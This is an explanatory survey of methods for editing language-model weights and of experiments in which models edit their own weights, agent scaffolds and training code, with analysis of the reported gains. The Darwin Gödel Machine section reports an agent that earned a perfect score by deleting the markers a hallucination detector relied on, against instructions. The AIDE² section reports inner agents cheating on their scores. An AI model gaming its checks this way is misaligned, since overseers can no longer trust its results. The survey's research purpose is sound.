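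According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held at a larger scale, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost \$100 million to train would cost \$10 billion to \$100 billion. The researchers also don't know how to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the model readable. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took them roughly a day of work, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

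*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

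### Editing a single fact

Changing one fact in a model doesn't require understanding the whole model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the model's intermediate results one at a time. Restoring a single result in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP blocks.

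Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of such a block as a store of keys and values. A list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a list $v = Wk$ that represents facts about it comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the numbers that reach $W$.
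2. It finds a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. It adds a matrix to $W$ so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys that the layer normally receives. The edit uses $C$ to change the values for those keys as little as possible.

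For example, let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$ and so returns $(1, 0)$, which stands for Seattle. The new value is $(0, 1)$, for Paris. Suppose that the layer's other keys are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

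The edited matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, as intended. But it also turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the edit changed two facts it should have left alone. In a real model the keys are thousands of numbers long and overlap less, so each edit changes other facts much less.

ROME worked well on single facts. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new answer nearly every time, and 96.4% of the time when they reworded the question. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it still preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same facts did almost as well on reworded questions but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

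These tests only compare the probabilities the model assigns to two answers. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model also wrote, falsely, that he had invented the first vaccine. An edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't automatically name it when asked for a landmark in Paris. And ROME is only partly a direct weight edit. It uses algebra to determine how to store the answer, but its second step finds a suitable value, $v_*$, by gradient descent, which is a small amount of training.

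### Many edits and realistic tests

A useful editing method would have to correct thousands of facts, and the damage from each edit accumulates. Suppose each edit disturbs some unrelated output by 1% in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the typical disturbance is $\sqrt{1000} \times 1\%$, or about 32%, and it is larger if the edits tend to push in the same direction. Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones.

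*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods by applying 1,000 edits in sequence under conditions closer to real use. The researchers stopped at 1,000 because existing methods do much worse with more. On average, the edited models gave the intended answer only 9.3% of the time. The best method, at 40.5%, was FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that applies ordinary gradient descent to a restricted part of the model.

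Some newer methods protect old facts by allowing changes only in directions that the protected keys don't use. In the small example, the matrix

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

moves the Space Needle to Paris and leaves $(1, 1)$ exactly as it was. But it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, a larger change than before. A store with two-number keys has room for only two independent requirements, and one with 6,400-number keys, as in GPT-2 XL, has room for 6,400. Protection of this kind can greatly delay the damage from repeated edits, but it can't make the space unlimited.

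A better reading of the weights might allow better edits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of their small model that is active when the text begins an emoticon, such as after a colon, and altered it by hand so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They also used gradient descent to train adapters to make the same change. Compared with the hand edit, an adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general, and one trained on 947 examples had fewer on both.

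The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it, which favoured the hand edit. But they also tried only the first editing technique that came to mind, and better ones may exist. The result suggests that editing by hand is most useful when good examples are scarce. The hand edit also relied on a decomposition produced by gradient descent, which takes far more compute than training one adapter.

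### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

Weight arithmetic changes a tendency without locating it first. Fierro and Roger introduced a version called contrastive weight steering in 2025. They fine-tune two copies of a model on small datasets, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the weights of the two copies, the edited model is

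$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big[(\theta_+ - \theta) - (\theta_- - \theta)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour. The subtraction removes what both copies learned, such as the format of the examples. If fine-tuning changed three weights by $(0.3, 0.2, 0)$ in one copy and by $(0.3, -0.2, 0)$ in the other, the difference is $(0, 0.4, 0)$, and only the second weight moves.

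This works because both copies start from the same weights. If two models were trained separately, their neurons would be in different orders, and subtracting one model from the other would produce mostly noise.

Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and to make a model misbehave on purpose. Its effects often carried over to new situations better than those of activation steering, which changes a model's intermediate results while it runs instead of changing its weights. They could also undo part of the sycophancy introduced by fine-tuning for another task while keeping the gains on that task. But pushing the behaviour too far degraded the model's general abilities, as one would expect if the same weights serve many purposes.

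### From correcting a model to making it more capable

All these edits require a known target. With ROME, an engineer must supply the right answer before searching for a value to store. Nobody can write down the value that would make a model better at legal reasoning in general, and an engineer with enough good examples to define that goal might as well use gradient descent. Weight arithmetic requires two models that already differ in the desired way. It could transfer a new skill from a fine-tuned copy, but someone would have to train the copy first.

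Some people hope that researchers will extract learned methods from a network and replace them with efficient code. This would work for addition, which a few machine instructions do faster and more reliably than Haiku's parallel paths, but it would gain little because a scaffold can already give the model a calculator. Other abilities seem to have no short replacement. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku responds to a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver results. These details activate features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features lead the model to ask about disturbed vision. The method is simple, but most of the ability consists of learned associations between symptoms and diseases, which would still have to be stored somewhere if code replaced the method.

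The bracket-counting circuit is a more promising example, because reading it exposed a weakness in a method that the model applies to every list. Gao and colleagues used what they learned to fool models, but didn't try to repair one. To fix the weakness, an engineer would probably add long nested lists to the training data, or change the architecture so that the model could count without averaging. Both fixes would change the training recipe, even though the flaw was found by reading the weights.

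## Experiments in which language models change weights

With the editing methods above, a person decides what to change and a program calculates the new weights. A network could in principle do both for itself. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later proposed the Gödel machine, described a "self-referential" neural network that could read and change all of its own weights. Every weight has an address. At each step, some of the network's outputs form the address of a weight, and the network receives that weight's value as an input. Other outputs give the address of a weight to change and the size of the change. The addresses can be short, since 40 binary digits can distinguish about 1.1 trillion weights ($2^{40}$).

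The network can change the weights that compute these changes, so one change can affect how it makes the next. In theory, this is a very pure form of recursive self-improvement. But a network with random weights would make random changes to itself and learn nothing, so Schmidhuber proposed using gradient descent to find good starting weights, over many trials in which the network modifies itself. The method is also slow. At one weight per step and 100 steps a second, a network would need over 300 years to change each of a trillion weights once. Later versions change whole matrices at a time, but the leading language models don't work this way.

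### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, cite Schmidhuber's network as a forerunner of their own method, SEAL. With SEAL, the model writes a text called a self-edit, which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate, and gradient descent turns the text into changes to the weights. To teach the model the contents of a short passage, SEAL goes through four steps:

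1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. Gradient descent fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After many such trials, the researchers train the model on the self-edits that helped most, so that it writes more like them.

The last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate forms, but training with them was unstable. In MIT News, Zweiger compares a self-edit to a study sheet that a student writes in order to learn from it.

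The model answered 33.5% of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, correctly after fine-tuning on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits also worked better than examples written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This suggests that a model can learn what kind of training text suits its own weights, although that text contains no more information than the original passage.

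The other test used visual puzzles from ARC, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model chose from set options which rotations and flips of the examples to add, and how fast and how long to train. After SEAL's training, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a right answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that this small model, with 1 billion weights, could solve after suitable training. Settings designed by people still did better than SEAL's.

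### Forgetting, cost and the choice of method

Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that a model loses some of its earlier knowledge when it learns one passage after another. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model answers one question with $w_1$ and another with $w_1 + w_2$, and the right answers are 1 and 3. With the weights $(1, 0)$, only the first answer is right. Gradient descent on the second question alone raises both weights equally, because they affect that answer equally, and stops at $(2, 1)$. The second answer is now 3, but the first has gone from 1 to 2. The weights $(1, 2)$ would get both right, and gradient descent would find them if the first question had stayed in the training data. SEAL's reward doesn't discourage this forgetting, because it depends only on questions about the current passage.

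Testing each self-edit takes a lot of computation because it requires fine-tuning a separate copy of the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used the same 50 training passages as SEAL and 15 self-edits for each, or 750 fine-tuned copies per round. If each copy took a minute, one round would take a single machine more than 12 hours. The model in that study had 8 billion weights, and each copy of a trillion-weight model would take roughly a hundred times as much computation to train.

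Cheong and colleagues tested whether a model could also choose the form of the text it trains on. In SEAL, researchers had written the instruction to list a passage's implications, and an alternative instruction to rewrite the passage in several ways. In the new study, the model wrote such instructions itself, chose some of the training settings, and learned from the results. Its best score was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instruction written by people. It beat the instruction to list implications only when it could consult a record of the best and worst earlier attempts.

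The model's proposals soon became very similar. Training on successful instructions makes the model more likely to repeat them and less likely to try alternatives, and the record of past successes gave it examples to copy. This is a problem for recursive self-improvement, which needs a supply of new methods. Even in this study the model didn't invent a new way of learning, because every weight update used gradient descent in a way the researchers had fixed.

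SEAL partly meets the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, since the model gets better at writing lessons for itself (self-edits) and keeps that skill. The researchers use the fine-tuned copies only as tests during training, then discard them. They also note that one model could write the lessons for another, so the method doesn't depend on the model teaching itself.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

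On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and two colleagues at MIT published a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable language models of the year, directly edited the weights of a small reasoning model. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the small model's internal numbers and removed that direction from the MLP weights of two layers. It tested its edits by running the small model and used no training.

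Removing a direction takes one line of algebra. Let $u$ be a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the unwanted direction, and let $W$ be a matrix through which a layer writes its output. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^\top W,$$

which shrinks the part of the output along $u$ by the fraction $\alpha$ and leaves the rest alone. If the output was $(3, 1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ gives $(2.85, 1)$.

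According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The newspaper's automated AI newsroom produced the article, so these figures need checking against the original post. If they are right, the edit turned about 200 failures into right answers. But the edit only removed something from the output of two layers, which can't have taught the small model that much mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems when it didn't get stuck.

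The same article reports that Astra couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model that rarely repeats itself. This fits the view that Astra was fixing repetition, a fault this model mostly lacks. But the evidence is weak, because this is a single failure and a model with 270 million weights may have little hidden ability for Astra to recover.

### A model that edits itself

In the MIT experiment, a strong model worked on a weak one. Fan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, had a model work on a copy of itself. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, and gave it its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in competition mathematics, and a Python session with gradient computation disabled. In each session, the model could make 20 requests to run the network, either to read its internal numbers or to answer problems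 with and without an edit. The edits affected only these test runs, so the copy that did the reasoning kept its original weights.

An answer counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning when it reached the token limit. Early in its sessions, the model noticed that nearly all its finished answers were right and that most of its lost marks came from unfinished ones. In one session, it compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and removed the difference from a late layer, which made its results worse. After several more failures, it tried layer 8, where it subtracted the average activations over 20 finished answers from the average over 20 unfinished ones and removed 5% of the resulting direction from two matrices. This edit improved results in all three of the model's tests. On 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2%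 to 58.3%. The gain is small and only just passes the usual test for statistical significance.

The researchers then changed the procedure. The model could test up to four edits side by side, and before it submitted one, the researchers' software checked the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't see. In eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits:

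| Session | Edit | Gain in the check, in points | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems (57.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract a measured direction five times over in the last layer | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 63.8% |

Chance could easily explain the first result, but not the other two. Session 8 had 439 answers that were right only with the edit and 182 that were right only without it. The researchers had also chosen the problems and the statistical test in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a comparison because it favored the edit.

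The edit in session 2 does more than remove a direction. With $\alpha = 5$, the output $(3, 1)$ in the example above becomes $(-12, 1)$, so the edit reverses the direction and makes it four times as strong. The edit in session 8 is even simpler. Most of this model's layers keep a running memory of the text, which fades a little with every token, and the time-step bias $b$ helps determine how fast. In layers of this type, the memory shrinks at each token by a factor of about

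$$e^{-A \ln(1 + e^{x + b})},$$

where $A$ is a learned rate and $x$ depends on the token. With $A = 0.1$ and $x + b = 0$, half of the memory remains after 10 tokens. Raise $b$ by 0.5 and 38% remains. The model's own explanation was that faster fading keeps its long reasoning from getting stuck.

### More ability or fewer unfinished answers

The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the unseen problems, and the model edited in session 8 did so on 26.1%. The original got 57.2% of all its answers right, which works out to 86.1% of those it finished. The edited model got 63.8% right, or 86.3% of those it finished. For the edit in session 2, the share is again 86.1%. So practically the whole gain came from finishing more answers, and there is no sign that the model reasons better when it finishes.

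This calculation could miss a small improvement in reasoning. The newly finished problems may be harder than the rest, and if so, keeping the rate at 86% would require slightly better reasoning. But nothing else in the results suggests such an improvement.

By the researchers' measure, 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop. The edit in session 8 reduced unfinished answers by 7.5 percentage points, so even if it removed every loop, it must also have helped the model finish some answers that were merely too long. The edited model is better for a user with a fixed token limit, but it improved by finishing more answers rather than by reasoning more accurately, and that gain has an upper limit. A model that always finished would score about 86% if the extra answers were as accurate as the others, and would probably score less.

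A memory that fades faster might also hurt the model's performance on other tasks, such as recalling a detail from the beginning of a long document. Fan and colleagues tested the model's edits to its own weights only on mathematics, so their results don't rule this out.

### Whether the gains build on each other

In the abstract, Fan and colleagues write that "over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rises", with each edit improving on the last. This is accurate only in a narrow sense, because every session started from the original weights, as they state elsewhere, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The model in session 8 had no information about session 2 and didn't have its edit. The rising line in the paper's first chart therefore shows three separate attempts, and the later ones happened to be better.

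The sessions differed only in their random seed, so their order is arbitrary. Three edits of different quality fall in ascending order by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the same rule of replacing the old edit with the new one would have lowered the score of the model in use from 63.8% to 57.8% or 61.3%.

The check before submission didn't protect against this, because it compared each edit with the original model, not the one in use. It also ranked the edits wrongly. The edit in session 2 gained 6.6 points in the check, while the best edit, in session 8, gained only 2.5, the same as the nearly useless edit in session 1. The check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final test 16,384, which may explain why their rankings differed. A system that improved itself over many rounds would need a more reliable way to identify its best version.

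Fan and colleagues list further rounds by the edited model as future work, so the self-improvement is so far not recursive. The experiment also doesn't show that the edited model is a better editor than the original. Combining the two good edits would probably produce overlapping gains, since both make the model finish more often.

### Repairing a damaged copy

For a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of one MLP matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems. The intact model then had to find and repair the damage, knowing only that some values were wrong. It compared the largest weight in each matrix it examined with that matrix's median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model wrote a rule that limits every weight to 15 times the median and applied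 it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On tests with images, which the model hadn't used while making the repair, the copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy.

The repair would have worked better if the model had changed only the matrix it had identified as damaged. When the researchers applied the rule to that matrix alone, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, so the changes to the other 19 matrices did considerable harm.

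This was clever debugging, but the task was easier than it sounds. The model doing the work was undamaged. Weaker noise had left the copy about as accurate as the original, so the researchers used noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights. Values that large are easy to find with a simple statistic, whereas a weakness in legal reasoning would leave no such outlier among the weights. The model also didn't recover what the noise had destroyed, since the new values in the damaged rows had almost nothing in common with the original ones. It made the noise small enough to be harmless, and the rest of the network worked well without those eight rows.

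### Larger and smaller models

Fan and colleagues also gave both tasks to smaller models of the same family and concluded that models gain the ability to edit themselves as they get larger. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. Nine in ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The model with 4 billion weights added random noise to its weights, which reduced its accuracy to zero in every test, and it finally withdrew its edits. The model with 9 billion weights also added noise, tested its edits only on problems it already failed, and submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. None of the three repaired its damaged copy.

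Larger models plausibly do this better, because the work consists of programming and careful experiments, and larger models are better at both. But the evidence is thin. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. In the session with the same token limit, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit. It succeeded only after the researchers shortened the answers so that it could run more tests. The researchers never tried the later procedure that produced the large gains on the smaller models. Fan and colleagues observe that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself".

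### Whether useful edits need gradients

Sceptics in the 2023 debate doubted that anyone could find useful weight changes without computing the gradient or something equivalent, or without measuring performance on real examples. They also doubted that direct weight edits would ever take less computation than training.

The experiments with Astra and Qwen refute the claim about gradients if it means that every useful edit requires one. Both models improved a network on problems it hadn't seen without computing a gradient. The claim about examples holds up much better. Qwen used hundreds of graded answers to find its edits and thousands more to test them, and many of its ideas were wrong. Even the direction it measured at layer 8, the difference between the averages for finished and unfinished answers, is close to a gradient. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of answers apart,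 starting with all its weights at zero, would move along exactly this direction in its first step of gradient descent.

The best edit, in session 8, changed the time-step bias. Unlike most weights, this bias has a name and a known function, because engineers built it into the architecture. The model could reason about it much as a programmer reasons about a setting in a configuration file. It then had to choose only one number, which takes just a few tests. Such adjustments, like the broad changes an experimenter might try on an emulated brain, don't need gradients, but they can't store a new fact or a new language.

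MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* shows that even random changes to a model's weights can be useful. The method adds random noise to the weights many times and keeps the versions that do best on a task. It then combines their answers by vote, trains a single model to reproduce the results, and repeats the cycle. A model with 7 billion weights reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which was better than two standard gradient-based methods of reinforcement learning achieved with the same amount of computation. The earlier calculation, in which a random step had a millionth of the effect of a gradient step, was about tiny steps that lower the error in general. This method makes larger changes, and many different ones can apparently raise a trained model's score on one narrow task. It still normally needs gradient descent to train the single model on the combined answers.

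The doubt about computation remains because Fan and colleagues didn't compare their edits with fine-tuning. In one session of the later kind, the model could generate up to 2,560 test answers of 4,096 tokens, or about 10 million tokens. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as running the model, so the same amount of computation would allow fine-tuning on roughly 850 full-length answers. An engineer could choose short, correct answers, which would probably teach the model to finish sooner. A fair comparison should also include the five sessions that produced no edit, and a short script that tries several values of the time-step bias, to find out how much the model's reasoning contributed.

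Gradient descent will probably work better than direct edits to the weights for teaching a model a skill, because testing an edit shows only whether that one edit helped. Direct edits look more promising for fixing a fault with a simple cause.

The Algorithmic Bridge drew a bolder conclusion from the MIT study, seeing it as a step towards recursive self-improvement with no human involved. It explained the study by the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computation eventually outperform methods designed by hand. In the 2023 debate, a sceptic had used the same lesson to argue the opposite, that thinking hard about which weights to change would work less well than simply training more. The lesson seems to support the sceptic, since editing weights directly is the handmade method even when a machine does it. Neither study has had much outside scrutiny.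 On 26 November, ten days after the paper by Fan and colleagues appeared, The Rio Times found no independent replication of its results.

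## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite agent code and training code

Language models can edit code much more easily than weights, because they are trained on a lot of code and a bad change often causes an error message. Researchers have let AI systems rewrite both the scaffold around a model and the code that trains one. In nearly all of these experiments, the system repeatedly proposes a change, runs the changed program, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score is good enough.

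### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. Because the agent is itself a piece of code, it can also edit its own files. The system repeats four steps:

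1. It picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code for it.
3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best versions attempt 200 in all.
4. The new version joins the archive unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

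The first step favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share $s$ of its tasks and has $n$ children, its chance of selection is roughly proportional to $s/(1+n)$. An agent that solves 40% and has no children is therefore about four times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50% and has four. Weak agents can also be chosen, which turned out to be useful, since the ancestors of the best final agent include two versions that scored worse than their parents.

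After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, compared with 30.7% on the full set. Such a drop is normal when a search picks the best of many noisy scores.

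The changes were sensible engineering. For example, the original agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, while a later version could replace a single passage. Other versions made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

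To test whether better agents were also better at improving agents, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Gains in that version soon levelled off, which is the paper's best evidence for recursive improvement. But this evidence depends on the agent's task being programming, because changing the agent is also programming. Even then, an agent can be better at one than the other. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses the mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement.

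A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new version.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's code put special markers around every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent could score at most 2 points.

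One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, including a filter that removed imaginary calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector found nothing, but the model could still invent results.

The researchers had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent the cheating entirely because the agent could still edit the file that contained the markers.

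### Making the improving procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the agent, but it couldn't change the human-written procedure the agent followed to look for improvements. A second system could improve that procedure, but then something else would have to improve the second system. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program and can also modify its own code.

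This matters most outside programming, where being good at a task may not help a system edit code. The researchers asked the system to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during its training. All scores are medians of five runs. The hyperagents' accuracy on papers rose from 0 to 71%, and their robot score from 0.060 to 0.372. With its original procedure, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both tasks. When the researchers rewrote its procedure by hand for these tasks, it reached 59% and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over this version wasn't statistically significant. The editable procedure seems to have replaced some human engineering, but it didn't clearly outperform it.

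A starting accuracy of 0 is also misleading, since guessing would do better. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the early gain came from learning the format.

The researchers also tested whether a better way of improving agents carries over to a new subject. They froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave each 50 attempts to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents reached 63% accuracy, compared with 0% for those that the original meta agent produced. Moving only the meta agent to the new subject gave 62%, and moving only the task agent gave 10%. The meta agents had added a record of which changes had helped and a memory for notes on past attempts, which would be useful in almost any subject.

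This head start didn't last, however. When the system could keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, it reached 64% with the experienced agents and 61% from scratch, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues say that the model, tasks and evaluation method all stayed fixed, and that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²

In July 2026, the company Weco AI reported AIDE², an experiment with two loops. The inner agent does machine-learning research by changing code and running experiments. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent and keeps versions that do better research. In eight days and about 100 steps, the outer agent took the inner one through seven versions. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the baseline was a research agent that experts had tuned by hand for two years. The new versions reportedly beat it on benchmarks that the outer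 agent's search hadn't used.

The system scored the inner agents on a measure they couldn't see, so a change that only helped an agent exploit its visible score didn't raise the hidden score. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that cheating by the inner agent fell from 63% to 34%. An assistant that cheated a third of the time would still need close supervision.

Weco claims "Level-1" recursive self-improvement. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) notes that a week after the announcement, the company hadn't released the code, the data or the material needed to repeat the experiment. The result is plausible, given how well similar loops have worked, but so far the only evidence for it is the company's own account.

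### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves algorithms outside its own scaffold. An engineer marks the part of a program that may change and supplies a second program that scores each new version. Gemini models then propose edits, drawing on a database of the best programs so far.

One task was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processors are idle, and those processors are then useless until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing power and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

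$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

A machine with $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$ scores −3, and one with $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$ scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first machine, where it uses both resources evenly. Google tested the formula in a simulator on past workloads and then used it in its data centres. Compared with the previous rule, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

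AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, compared with a version tuned by experts, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Saving 1% of the cost of a \$100 million training run is still worth \$1 million, but it doesn't make the next model more intelligent.

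### Automated experiments on a small GPT

In March 2026, Karpathy published autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines based on nanochat, his ChatGPT-style system. According to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List), a person writes general research instructions in a text file, and an AI agent edits the training code. The agent trains a small GPT for exactly five minutes and measures its loss on text that the GPT hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

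The fixed training time makes very different changes comparable. For instance, the agent can make the network larger, but a larger network trains on less text in five minutes.

Bhavsar, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that about 20 of some 700 changes were kept. Together they reduced the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%. The gain is more impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the baseline code himself. However, the project had recently achieved a larger reduction by other means. Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, gives the training time as about two hours, down from three a month earlier. According to Vibe Code HQ, the agent worked for about 48 hours on a 12-layer network, and the changes also helped a 24-layer one.

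Anthropic has used a similar task to compare its own models. A model receives working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and must make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The average speed-up over the starting code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

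This rise in less than a year shows that the models became much better at optimising code. But the size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. Karpathy's microgpt, for example, is written in plain Python and could be sped up far more. Experts have already spent years improving the code that trains commercial models, so a 52-fold speed-up there is unlikely. In *Reward hacking society, RSI data from Anthropic; and RL-based quadcopter racing*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, sees "preliminary signs" of recursive self-improvement in the company's wider internal data, but that evidence is separate from this test.

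### Training a model with 30 billion weights

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tried the loop on a much larger model, an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights. Their system at Amazon did the post-training, the fine-tuning that follows a model's first long round of training, to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight copies of an AI agent worked in parallel. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the others each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. Another agent read the results and planned the next round.

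The baseline, a recipe written by people, scored 0.80 on the competition's leaderboard. The scores after the four rounds were 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. The system ranked 8th out of about 4,000 entries at the time of the report.

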